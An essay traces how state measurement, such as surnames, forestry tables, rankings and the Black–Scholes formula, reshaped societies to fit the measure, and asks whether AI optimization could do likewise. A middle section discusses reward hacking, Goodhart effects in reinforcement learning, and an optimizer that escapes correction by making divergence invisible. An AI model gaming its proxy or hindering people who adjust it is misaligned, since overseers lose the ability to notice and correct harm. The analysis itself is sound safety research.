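# How making society legible reshaped it to fit the measure, and whether AI would do the same

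## Legibility, proxies and the problem of divergence

In the study of government, legibility is the degree to which an outside authority can use its own files to read, record and compare a society. The political scientist James C. Scott used the idea in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) to explain how states learned enough about their subjects to tax them, conscript them and prevent rebellion. Much of that knowledge depended on reforms that now seem ordinary: permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, fixed land tenure, and cadastral maps, which are official maps linking each parcel of land to an owner or taxpayer. Scott argued that these reforms also changed the societies they recorded.

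Researchers in artificial intelligence face a related difficulty. They cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable proxy, which can diverge from what they want. A common reply is that people can watch for this divergence and correct it. The history of the state is relevant to that reply because officials sometimes removed the mismatch between their records and society by changing people and land to fit the records.

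### What officials could not know

The premodern state knew very little about the people it governed, and Scott calls it "partially blind". It had no detailed map of its land or population, and no common unit into which officials could translate what they did know. This ignorance cost the state revenue. In seventeenth-century France, according to the historian James Collins, whose work Scott draws on, people often did not pay the main direct land tax at all, and no community paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown made up the shortfall with forced loans and the sale of offices, or quartered troops on towns, which often ruined the towns.

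The people who lived in these places understood them. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so a traveller in either town knows from the name where the road goes. But Killingworth, Haddam, Madison and Meriden each have a Durham Road too. An ambulance dispatcher can't tell from the name which road is meant, so on state maps it is Route 77. Without a system like this, an outsider has to rely on a local guide, who may have reasons to mislead. Local elites kept their communities hard to read partly to keep outsiders dependent on such guides.

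Route 77 is a small example of a state simplification, a standard category or unit that records only the part of a local practice that officials need. The number identifies one road for any stranger but leaves out where it leads. To build larger facts from such units, officials fix a common code, sort every case into it, and add up the cases. This gives them totals that nobody had before, such as the number of men of military age or the distribution of tuberculosis patients by income. The process also loses a good deal of detail. Someone who picks fruit in autumn, mends nets in winter and minds a neighbour's children all year is counted in employment statistics only as gainfully employed or not.

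Scott sees the value of this simplification. A city map that showed every pothole would be useless, and standard records have saved lives. The US disease-control agency in Atlanta, for example, first identified Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through its network of sample hospitals. The same capacity can also be used to kill. In 1941 the statistics office of Nazi-occupied Amsterdam produced a map with one dot for every ten Jews, which guided the round-up of the city's Jewish population.

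Scott's more ambitious claim is that officials can use such maps, "when allied with state power", to remake much of what they depict. The power, he points out, lies with the people who use the map and not in the map. A cadastral map may start as a list of people to tax. Once courts treat its entries as the law of property, its categories become the rights that people have, and a villager who grazes a field by customary right has no document to show a judge.

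James C. Scott based his model of how legibility reshapes society on forestry. From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony estimated timber by sorting trees into size classes and calculating the volume of a standard tree for each class. Later they cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted trees of one age in straight rows, until the forests resembled their tables fairly closely.

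People sometimes change the things a state measures in response to being measured. From the 1790s until 1917, French officials taxed houses by the number of windows and doors, which tracked a house's size quite well and could be counted by walking around the outside. Peasants began to build and renovate with as few openings as possible, and Scott writes that this harmed rural health for more than a century. In Cato Unbound he calls this a "fiscal Heisenberg principle", after the idea in physics that measuring a thing disturbs it.

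None of these efforts fully succeeded. Scott writes that state records transformed the reality they described, "although never so thoroughly as to precisely fit the grid". Villagers went on grazing animals and poaching firewood in the new forests, and people evaded taxes. The reforms differed in how closely reality came to fit the records and in how much harm this did.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

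The French window count was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. People use proxies because the real thing is hard to measure.

Problems start when people act on the proxy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is a later paraphrase. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more tightly, as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a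 goal and its proxy to collapse.

The testing researcher Daniel Koretz gives the example of a vocabulary test, recounted in Education Week (2008). A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a test has room for perhaps 40. Those 40 words matter only as a sample.

Suppose the testers draw their 40 words at random from a list of 20,000, of which the student knows 11,000. She should get about 22 right, which scales up to the correct total of 11,000 for the whole list. Luck will shift her score by about three in either direction. Now suppose her teacher gets hold of the test and drills her on the 18 words she does not know, so that she scores 40. The same scaling then gives her a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although she knows only 11,018.

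Those roughly 9,000 missing words are an example of proxy divergence, a gap between the proxy's result and the purpose it was meant to serve. The test hasn't changed, and the student does know all 40 words, but her answers are no longer evidence of how many of the other 19,960 she knows.

Something like this seems to have happened in American schools. Under No Child Left Behind, a federal law of 2002, schools faced penalties for poor results on state exams. Education Week notes that state scores then rose significantly more than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of students, with little at stake for any school. The economist Brian Jacob also compared state exams with the national test in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, and found considerable score inflation in several states, including states with quite different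 testing systems. Such a gap does not establish the cause, since the two exams may cover different material, but it does show that the state scores alone were a poor guide to how much students had learned.

Drilling is one route to divergence, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe four. A college that admits only the top scorers selects partly for luck, because luck usually contributes to a high score (they call this regressional). Extreme scores may arise under conditions where the old relationship between score and knowledge no longer holds (extremal). Whoever runs the system may break the link by intervening, as a teacher does by changing the grades (causal). People with their own aims may try to influence the measure because they know someone else will act on it (adversarial).

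AI developers apply far more pressure to their measures than any school does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers cannot observe the true objective, so they train models on a proxy reward built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, judging whether a response is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, so OpenAI trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer and treats those predictions as the objective.

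Optimizing a proxy tends to help at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that it improves the true objective up to a point, after which the correlation between the two breaks down and further optimization makes things worse. This happened with high probability across a wide range of environments. It may also happen without warning. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a proxy can look entirely sound under weak optimization and fail under strong enough optimization, so a good record provides only limited reassurance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers inevitably give a general-purpose system an objective slightly different from the one they intended, and that if nothing limits the optimization, they eventually lose control of the system.

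### Correcting a proxy as it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a simple model of the damage. A person values several attributes of the world, but a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

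Suppose the feed starts with revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a total value of 20. A machine that maximizes only revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to their minimum, say zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1. The general theorem is that if the optimization settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

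Whether people end up worse off than they began depends on a further condition. Neth objects that the original paper's proof of harm works only if some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum. He suggests a more modest condition, that some missing attribute is above its minimum today and that any feasible world where it fell to that minimum would be worse than the present one. The feed meets this condition, since with diversity at zero the other three attributes cannot add up to more than about 17.3. Even so, the theorem concerns the long run and gives no rate. It also assumes that the machine can trade any attribute for any other, whereas many things people value occur together and are hard to separate. A weak optimizer with a mediocre proxy may therefore do little harm.

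But why would anyone leave a bad proxy in place? Schools replace their tests and developers retrain their models. Continual correction means repeatedly noticing proxy divergence and repairing the proxy or the system that optimizes it, and in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell it works. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. Each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the value gained from a little more of an attribute, divided by the resources it uses up:

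$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

Here U is total value, C is the resource constraint and s_i is the amount of attribute i. For the feed this equals 1/(2s_i), so resources add the most value when they go to the scarcest attributes. With revenue at 7 and diversity at 3, resources put into diversity add more than twice as much value as the same resources put into revenue, so the next proxy should include diversity. Each short step raises total value if some attributes are clearly more sensitive than the rest and the machine wastes nothing.

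The guarantee holds only if the person sees the actual state of the world, including attributes that the current proxy omits. The machine must also change things slowly relative to the time people take to react, and it must not hinder anyone who wants to adjust its proxy.

Neth finds it hard to assume that people can measure every attribute and its importance, because people who could would hardly need a proxy. He considers a looser policy, "chill optimization", under which people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop, try to construct a better proxy and start again. This policy doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, but it requires much less information. Even that may be more than people can know, because harm can arrive long after the optimization that caused it, and an unrelated disaster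 can make a good proxy look bad.

Whether strict or loose, correction depends on somebody noticing the divergence. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described how people might lose that ability as AI systems grow more capable. The divergence is easy to notice in the vocabulary test. If a tester gives the student 40 different words from the list, her score falls back to about 22. The words she never learned are still in use, so the tester can ask about them.

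Suppose, though, that publishers, employers and newspapers gradually came to use only the 40 words on the test, and the rest of the language fell out of use. A tester who drew a fresh sample from the words people still used would find that the test-taker knew every one. Her score would be accurate, and only someone who remembered the older language or tried to read its books would notice the loss. What happens to correction if people change the world until it matches the proxy?

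## Three ways a measure and the world come to agree

When a measure doesn't match the world, people can make them match by revising the measure, changing the world, or changing only what they report. Reshaping means changing the world to fit the measure.

It can be impossible to tell from the records alone which of these happened. Suppose a forest office compares the timber its tables predict with the timber its foresters deliver. In the northern forest, the tables predict 1,000 cubic metres and the foresters deliver 900, so the office corrects the tables to 900. In the eastern forest, the tables predict 900 and the foresters deliver 800, so the foresters replant with a faster-growing species and a later harvest brings in 900. The southern forest has the same shortfall as the eastern one, but the head forester writes 900 in the report. All three entries now show 900 predicted and 900 delivered.

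An inspector could find the revision in the north by comparing the tables with an old copy, and could expose the false report in the south by counting logs. The eastern forest would pass any such check because it really yields 900 cubic metres. If the new trees deprived villagers of firewood and grazing, the loss would not appear in the ledger, which never recorded either.

Reshaping isn't bad in itself. If a health ministry has vaccinated 80% of children and continues until it reaches its target of 95%, it has changed the world to fit a number, which is the purpose of a target. The harm comes when people change the recorded feature at the expense of what it was supposed to indicate. Not every response to a measure counts as reshaping. The French peasants who built with fewer windows changed their houses, but this made windows a worse guide to a house's size, so the gap between the measure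 and the world grew.

A predictive model can also come to agree with the world either by fitting it or by changing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these learning and steering. A platform can learn what people like, or steer them towards what it already predicts. Repeated retraining may end in performative stability, where a model is the best fit to the data its own use produces.

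### Categories that create the fact they record

Some official categories can't easily be wrong, because they create the facts they record. The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances that do this performative. Saying "I apologize", for example, is how a person apologizes. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) borrows another example from the sociologist Barry Barnes, in which an absolute monarch makes Robin Hood an outlaw by declaring him one. A registered surname works similarly. Once the law treats the register as decisive, a man's legal surname is whatever is written there, even if his neighbours call him something else.

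A timber table estimates how much wood a forest contains, and that wood exists whether or not anyone fills in the table. The estimate can be wrong, and even an accurate one can be a poor guide to what the forest is worth.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to using Austin's word "performative" for both kinds of case. Saying "I promise" is itself part of making a promise, whereas an economic formula can affect prices only by causing people to trade differently. The sociologist Kieran Healy argues in *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006) that people in one sense "perform" everything about a market, because they produce it by acting together, but that this is true of any social practice and so not very interesting. A claim that a measure reshaped the world is more informative, because the measure could have failed to fit.

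The same category can define a fact in one use and stand in for something else in another. A man's legal surname is whatever the register says it is, so the register can't be wrong about it. But officials also use surnames for purposes such as finding taxpayers, and there the surname stands in for a person's identity. If forty men in a district share a registered surname, the register is right about all of them but little help in finding any one of them.

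Wheat grades in nineteenth-century Chicago are a good test because the same label served both purposes. MacKenzie, drawing on the historian William Cronon, recounts that farmers used to ship their grain in sacks and owned it until it reached the final buyer. Railways and steam-powered grain elevators replaced the sacks with giant bins, where grain from different farms was irreversibly mixed. Each owner received a receipt for an equal quantity of similar grain. Inspectors graded the bins. No. 1 white winter wheat had to be "plump, well cleaned and free from other grains", while No. 2 was sound but less clean. Traders could then buy and sell 5,000 bushels of No. 2 before anyone had harvested it.

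When a trader settled a contract, wheat that an inspector had passed as No. 2 counted as No. 2, so the inspector's decision came close to creating the fact. For a miller, the grade stood for the quality of the grain. If an elevator operator blended clean wheat with dirty wheat until the bin only just passed, the trader would still have what the contract promised, but the miller would have worse wheat under the same label. This fits the argument, because the grade diverges only where it stands for something else. Even for the trader, the grade was not completely reliable, because it rested on an inspector's judgement against a written standard, and people in Chicago often had reason to doubt the inspectors' honesty.

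### Related ideas

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief comes true because people act on it. For example, depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Reshaping can happen without any belief, true or false. MacKenzie points out that a model built into procedures and equipment can have effects even when the people using it are sceptical of it or don't know it exists.

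The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about looping effects, in which people change in response to how experts classify them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, places finance among the fields where such two-way effects occur. A loop can move people away from a category as easily as towards it, and it may never settle. It also requires subjects who can respond to being classified. Trees can't, so looping doesn't explain how foresters reshaped forests so thoroughly.

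Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), used the word convergence for the process in which classifications and social worlds come to fit each other. The term covers adjustment on both sides, but someone trying to correct a measure needs to know which side changed. A forestry office that discovers an error in its timber table can revise the table, but replanting the forest to fit the table may remove the evidence of an error.

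Reactivity, the broadest of these ideas, covers any change in behaviour that occurs because people know they are being observed or measured, including honest effort, cheating and bricking up windows. People can react without trying to manipulate the measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of drivers who all follow a forecast of the fastest route and so congest it. Their reaction makes the forecast wrong, so it doesn't count as reshaping, which would make the forecast right.

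### Law school rankings

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known study of reactivity to a public measure. It examined the ranking of American law schools that the magazine U.S. News & World Report has published every year since 1990. At the time, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Another 25% came from selectivity, mostly the test scores and college grades of its entering students, and 20% came from graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam. Resources such as spending per student made up the last 15%.

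Law schools suited the question because this one ranking dominated the field and covered almost every accredited school. Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and faculty at schools across the ranking, and compared the interviews with documents and ranking data. They identified two mechanisms by which the ranking changed the schools.

One way a measure and the world come to agree is through a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools of nearly equal quality can be ranked several places apart because of a trivial difference in score. More of the stronger applicants then choose the higher-ranked school. The next year the lower-ranked school has weaker entering students, so the difference in quality is now real and the formula gives the school a lower score. Reputation surveys can have a similar effect. Most of the academics and lawyers surveyed know little about most of the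 schools, so they may rely on a school's previous rank.

The other mechanism was commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts of a single quantity. A school that trains lawyers for its own region and one that produces legal scholars have different purposes, but on a single scale one ranks above the other, and the comparison no longer includes anything the formula leaves out.

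Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. They spent heavily on brochures for the people who filled in reputation surveys. Careers staff had less time to advise students because they were tracking down graduates to record their jobs. Some schools also gamed the rules. The formula counted only full-time students' test scores, so a school could keep weaker applicants out of its average by placing them in a part-time programme.

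These responses are hard to tell apart. In a class of five with admission test scores of 150, 152, 158, 160 and 165, the median is 158. If the school moves its two lowest-scoring students into the part-time programme, the reported median rises to 160, though mostly the school's records have changed. The median also rises to 160 if the school instead uses a scholarship to attract an applicant with 162 in place of the one with 152, which changes who studies there.

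In 2009 U.S. News began counting part-time students too. This change dealt with the reclassified students but could not address the scholarships, because they had produced an accurate number. A dean who comes to want the higher rank for its own sake goes further. This is value capture, in which a simplified measure replaces people's original, richer aims.

The study is more convincing about how schools responded than about how much the ranking changed them. Its interviews depend on what administrators remembered and were willing to say. Because the ranking covered nearly every school, the study had no comparable unranked schools to show what would have happened without it.

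### The Black–Scholes option formula

Financial markets allow a more exact measurement of fit. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, known as the strike price, by a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, derived it by a different route. For an option that the holder can use only on the final date, on a share that pays no dividend, the formula is:

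$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

C is the price of the option, S the share price, K the strike price, T the time to expiry in years and r the riskless interest rate. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to fluctuate. The reasoning is that a trader could copy the option's payoff by continuously adjusting a mix of shares and borrowed money. If the option cost more or less than the copy, someone could make a riskless profit from the difference.

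Nobody can observe volatility directly, so traders often use the formula in reverse, to work out volatility from an option's price. For an option with six months to run and a strike price of $100, on a share trading at $100 with an interest rate of zero, the formula gives a price of $5.64 if volatility is 20% and $7.04 if it is 25%. If the option's market price is $7.04, its "implied volatility" is therefore 25%. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on that share with the same end date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Checking whether they did became the main test of the formula.

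Option prices fitted the formula only loosely at first. Black and Scholes compared it with a broker's records from the small New York options market and found that sellers generally got better prices than it implied. The larger Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. According to MacKenzie, Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices there were even further from the formula than New York's, but by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies had become economically insignificant.

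*Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein 1994) measured how well the formula fit option prices before and after the October 1987 stock market crash. Rubinstein took pairs of options that differed only in strike price and, for each pair, chose the volatility that minimized the larger of the formula's two percentage errors. Whatever volatility was used, the formula would misprice at least one of the two options by at least that minimized error. His figures for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are for pairs with one strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above it.

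| Period | Options on | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Individual shares | about 2% |
| 1986 | S&P 500 index | 0.7% |
| 1987 | S&P 500 index | 1.6% |
| 1988 | S&P 500 index | 7.0% |
| 1990 | S&P 500 index | 11.2% |
| 1992 | S&P 500 index | 15.3% |

These figures begin after traders had adopted the formula, and the earlier studies used other methods, so no single series covers the whole story.

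MacKenzie argues that use of the formula helped produce the good fit. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which narrowed the differences between the options' implied volatilities. Rubinstein's test measured these same differences.

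The formula also helped change the market's rules. It assumes that traders can borrow freely to buy shares, but a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T restricted such borrowing. Options dealers won permission to hedge entirely with borrowed money, provided that their shareholdings stayed close to the ratio calculated with the formula. The assumption became more accurate because regulators relied on the formula.

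MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian performativity", meaning that using a model makes economic processes more like the model. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that option theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed to fit its assumptions, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. Authority alone would not have made the theory succeed. MacKenzie notes that if Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published prices twice as high, anyone who bought at those prices would have systematically lost money, and other traders would have exploited the error.

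On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. The Black-Scholes formula assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which such a fall practically never happens. One later calculation put the probability of that day's drop in index futures at 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Afterwards traders paid much more for options that protected them against a crash, which Rubinstein called "crash-o-phobia". In 1986 implied volatility had ranged from about 18.5% at low strike prices to 17% at high ones. By 1992 it ranged from about 19% to 12.5%.

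The formula may have contributed to its own failure. Some investors used "portfolio insurance", an application of option theory meant to limit their losses, and this may have deepened the crash. MacKenzie uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases where using a model makes the world less like the model, but he finds it impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

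MacKenzie argues that the fit should have lasted if the formula had simply been correct and traders had gradually learned to use it. The break is therefore good evidence against that simpler explanation, but it doesn't establish that using the formula caused the earlier fit. Traders could have underestimated crashes before 1987 for other reasons and then learned from the crash that year.

Mixon (2009) compared modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones, set long before the formula existed, and found the same uneven pattern of implied volatilities in both. Mixon concludes that modern models and exchanges haven't fundamentally altered how traders price options, although the general level of prices has moved much closer to the models. The main change in that level came as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, which suggests that the exchange itself caused much of it. But if the uneven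 pattern is normal, the nearly even pattern that Rubinstein found between 1976 and 1986 needs an explanation, and traders' use of the formula is a plausible one.

The economist Nicolas Brisset argues that the formula was never self-fulfilling, because the crash showed that the financial world had never fitted the theory behind it. Much of this disagreement depends on what has to fit the theory. Rubinstein's main test compares option prices with each other and leaves out comparisons between implied volatility and the underlying index's actual movements. Traders could bring option prices into line by buying and selling options, but that didn't make a crash less likely.

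## Permanent surnames

A tax list is useful only if next year's collector can identify the people on it. Scott describes a tax collector in medieval England, where 90% of men had one of six first names: John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard or Henry. Suppose a district has 900 men with these names, their fathers and grandfathers had the same six names, and every combination is equally common. Each first name then belongs to 150 men. If the collector also writes down each man's father's name, there are 36 combinations, each shared by 25 men. Adding the grandfather's name still leaves about four men per combination.

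Neighbours got round this with bynames, informal second names referring to a person's work, home, appearance or family. But bynames changed. *Eradicating Women's Surnames* (Anthony, 2018) gives the example of a fair-haired boy known as John Whitehead who grows up to make carts and becomes John Carter. Two people could also know the same man by different bynames, such as Robert Thomasson, after his father, and Robert Wood, after where he lived. Patronymics, names formed from the father's first name, changed with every generation. In Scott's example, William Robertson's son is Thomas Williamson, and Thomas's son is Henry Thompson, so Henry's name doesn't show who his grandfather was.

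In some societies, a person has different names in childhood and adulthood, and still others for joking, mourning or talking to in-laws. Scott, John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias argue in *The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States* (2002) that such names, like the Durham Road, are clear to insiders but not to a stranger dealing with many places at once. An officer with a conscription list is such a stranger, and a village that expects him to take its young men has little reason to help him.

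Florence ran into this problem in 1427, when it tried to record the age, home and wealth of all its subjects. A typical man gave his own name, his father's and perhaps his grandfather's, as in "Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo". Even that might not identify him, because families tended to reuse names in alternate generations. Florence eventually went back to its older tax system. Scott attributes the failure to popular resistance, uncooperative local elites and the cost and labour of the survey, so unclear names were only part of the problem.

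### From the register to everyday use

Many English surnames began as second names that clerks wrote down to tell one John from another. If a John didn't offer one, the clerk made one up. Scott thinks many people in fourteenth-century records probably never knew the surname written down for them.

A second name helps trace a family only if it stays the same from father to son. Some governments required this. The Qin state in China apparently began imposing inherited surnames around the fourth century BC, though historians dispute the timing. It also held male heads of household responsible for their families' taxes. Austria required Jews to take surnames in 1787, and Napoleon issued a similar decree in 1808.

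People can easily ignore such a rule until they need the registered name to sell a field or bring a court case. Even a reluctant taxpayer has reason to want accurate records, because a collector who confuses him with someone else may make him pay twice.

English families had a stronger reason to keep a surname after Edward I clarified the law of landholding in the late thirteenth century. The eldest son's right to inherit became more secure, and having his father's surname helped him prove his claim. Scott supposes that for a long time people had two names, one for their neighbours and a fixed one for officials. As they dealt with officials more often, they came to use the fixed name with everyone except close friends and family.

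A clerk can settle a man's legal name at once by entering it in the register, but society changes to fit the register only later, when his neighbours and children start to use the name. From then on, a clerk who checks the register against the village will find that they match.

### The Philippines: the Clavería decree

In the Philippines, Spanish officials tried to complete all these steps in about a year. On 21 November 1849 the governor-general, Narciso Clavería, decreed that Filipinos must have permanent, inherited surnames. He complained that they chose saints' names arbitrarily, so that thousands of people shared the same one. Cruikshank (2021), in *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos*, argues that this complaint was misleading, because the state's real difficulty was that parents didn't pass their surnames on. One household could contain several surnames, so officials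 could not use them to work out who was related to whom. The state could use any surname, whether it came from a saint or a tree, as long as children inherited it.

Clavería's office compiled a catalogue of names from Spanish surnames, local names collected by the religious orders, and words for plants, minerals, places and the arts. Its size is usually given as 60,662 names, but The Philippine Star's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023) counts 53,517 after leaving out blanks, duplicates and illegible entries. Provincial governors gave each town all or part of the catalogue. The parish priest then worked with town officials to make sure every family chose or received a name, and drew up a list of old and new surnames in three clean copies. Families that had used the same surname for several generations could keep it.

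Clavería also wanted to use the names in a register. He planned eight columns, including each person's age, occupation, tax and labour obligations and exemptions, and a ninth for monthly updates. Scott reports a forecast that the list might cost 20,000 pesos to create and would bring in an extra 100,000 to 200,000 pesos a year. To enforce the names, Clavería told schoolteachers to forbid pupils from using any others, and he forbade priests and officials to accept any petition or deed without the official surname. Scott suspects that the rule on documents mattered more, since very few children went to school.

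Some priests objected. Victorino del Moral, a Franciscan, had about 14,000 parishioners spread over a town and 61 outlying settlements. In August 1850 he wrote that his registers were already incomplete, and that a man who lived in the parish today might be in Manila tomorrow. He also thought the decree would violate a family's right to name its children and would replace Christian names with the names of trees and animals. He asked the government to suspend or revoke it, at least in the highlands. Cruikshank found no record of a reply.

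It is not certain how fully officials carried out the decree. The Philippine Star says that most towns under Spanish rule had complied by December 1850. Cruikshank finds the evidence sparse, but some of it is good. In the parish of Tigaon, the historian Norman Owen found an 1851 register that gives each person's old and new names. The historian Michael Cullinane reports that all the parishes of Cebu had complied by the end of 1850. Scott takes non-Spanish surnames such as Magsaysay and Macapagal as a sign that some people escaped the exercise, but this is weak evidence because the catalogue itself contained local names and some families were allowed to keep their existing surnames.

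The wider plan for a complete register did much worse. Local officials sent in partial returns or none, and an attempted census in 1872 was a fiasco. Even so, Scott writes that by the twentieth century the great majority of Filipinos had surnames from Clavería's scheme, because they increasingly needed them to deal with the state.

The new names made families easier to follow after 1850 but harder to trace back before then. Scott says that most registers left out people's previous names, although the decree required them, so officials could no longer trace property and tax payments back past the change. Some previous names were recorded, however. Besides the Tigaon register, Batangas History's *Narciso Claveria's 1849 Decree and the Surnames of the People of Lipa* (2019) includes a list for the town of Lipa that sets previous names beside new ones.

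Surnames also began to mislead people who knew nothing of the decree. According to the Philippine Star, many Filipinos still take a Spanish surname as a sign of a Spanish ancestor, or a shared surname as a sign of kinship, when two unrelated families may have picked the same name from the same page of the catalogue. In the province of Albay, surnames can show where people came from, because officials there handed out the catalogue in alphabetical order. Nearly all the new surnames in the district of Tabaco began with B or C, and Owen used those initials to identify people who had moved from Tabaco to Tigaon. Scott describes alphabetical distribution as the general practice, but according to Owen most of the Philippines did not follow it.

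### Turkey: the Surname Law

The Turkish republic let people choose their surnames, within limits. *Family Names* (Parkin and Coates, 2024) treats its Surname Law of 21 June 1934 as the model case of a society adopting inherited surnames all at once. The Ottoman government had never required them. Most Muslims used a first name and, when necessary, added a title, a nickname, a birthplace or their father's name.

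Under the new law, every family had to register a surname within about two years. The husband, as head of the household, had the right to choose it, and officials assigned names to families who did not choose. The law prohibited surnames that referred to a rank or office, a tribe, or a foreign race or nation. A separate law that year abolished titles such as *bey* and *pasha*.

These rules affected how people could describe themselves. An older name might have told a stranger that a man came from a notable family or a particular tribe, but the law kept much of that out of the register. Parkin and Coates note that people often used their new surnames to declare that they belonged to the new order, as with Öztürk, which means "genuine Turk". But many chose with official guidance. The register entry would be the same for a man who was proud to be called Öztürk and one who took the name because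 a clerk suggested it. The register also wouldn't show how many people with Turkish-sounding names spoke Kurdish at home.

### Canada: disc numbers and Project Surname

Canada first tried to identify Inuit without changing their names. Inuit traditionally had no surnames. Parents named a child after a relative or another respected person, often someone who had recently died, and the child took on that person's relationships along with the name. A woman might call a small boy "mother" because he had her mother's name. Names didn't indicate a child's sex or who the father was.

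Police, doctors and traders found these names hard to spell and even harder to match between lists. From 1941 the federal government gave each Inuk a small disc stamped with a number, which they were to wear or keep at hand. Later numbers began with E or W, for the eastern or western Arctic. Officials used the numbers for medical records and, from 1945, for family allowances. The system worked reasonably well for identification, and Inuit could go on naming their children as before.

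Many Inuit still came to resent the discs. Other Canadians did not have to wear a number, and some officials used the numbers instead of names. Simonie Michael, the first Inuk elected to the council of the Northwest Territories, objected to being addressed by number. The territorial government responded with Project Surname. Between about 1968 and 1971, Abraham Okpik, an Inuk, travelled from settlement to settlement and asked families to choose a surname. Many took the first name of a father or grandfather.

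The surnames removed an indignity, but they altered more of Inuit life than the numbers had. A name that had belonged to one person and his namesakes now passed to all his descendants, and wives usually went on the list under their husbands' surnames. In *Names, Numbers, and Northern Policy* (1994), the main study of the project, Valerie Alia criticized the project for imposing a southern Canadian idea of the family, with a man at its head. The older custom survived in first names, since Inuit parents still name children after relatives, but an official reading the new lists would see only the father's line.

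### England: surnames without a decree

Scott writes that permanent surnames were a state project "in almost every case". England is a difficult case for this view, because no English government ever ordered people to take one. Anthony points out that under the common law, people could choose their own names and change them for any reason except fraud. Surnames remained fluid until around the seventeenth century.

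Scott infers the state's influence from who acquired surnames first. In England, the upper classes and the south had them before the lower classes and the north, and people in Scotland and Wales acquired them later still. In Tuscany's records for 1427, a third of households in Florence declared a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Surnames spread first where people had most to do with officials. But those people also tended to have more property to leave to their children and more neighbours with the same first name. Anthony lists all three as causes, and the pattern can't separate them.

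When a woman was due to inherit an estate, her husband sometimes took her surname to attach himself to the property and keep her family's name alive. Henry Gough did this as late as 1796, becoming Henry Calthorpe when he married Barbara Calthorpe. Such a change didn't help a tax office, so the state's desire for legibility cannot explain the custom, but a family's desire to hold on to land can. The state still had a part in it, since its courts decided who owned the land. In England, it seems fairer to say that taxation and property law gave people reasons to keep surnames than to say that the state imposed them.

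England also lost most of the surnames that came from women, a loss its later records don't show. Medieval women often had their own bynames, such as Stevendoghter or Bredsellestere (a female bread seller), and some children took their mother's surname. This became less common during the seventeenth century. By about the eighteenth, courts were strictly enforcing coverture, the doctrine that a married woman had no legal identity apart from her husband's, and nearly all wives and children took the husband's name. A few surnames that came from women survive unrecognized, such as Madison, "son of Maddy".

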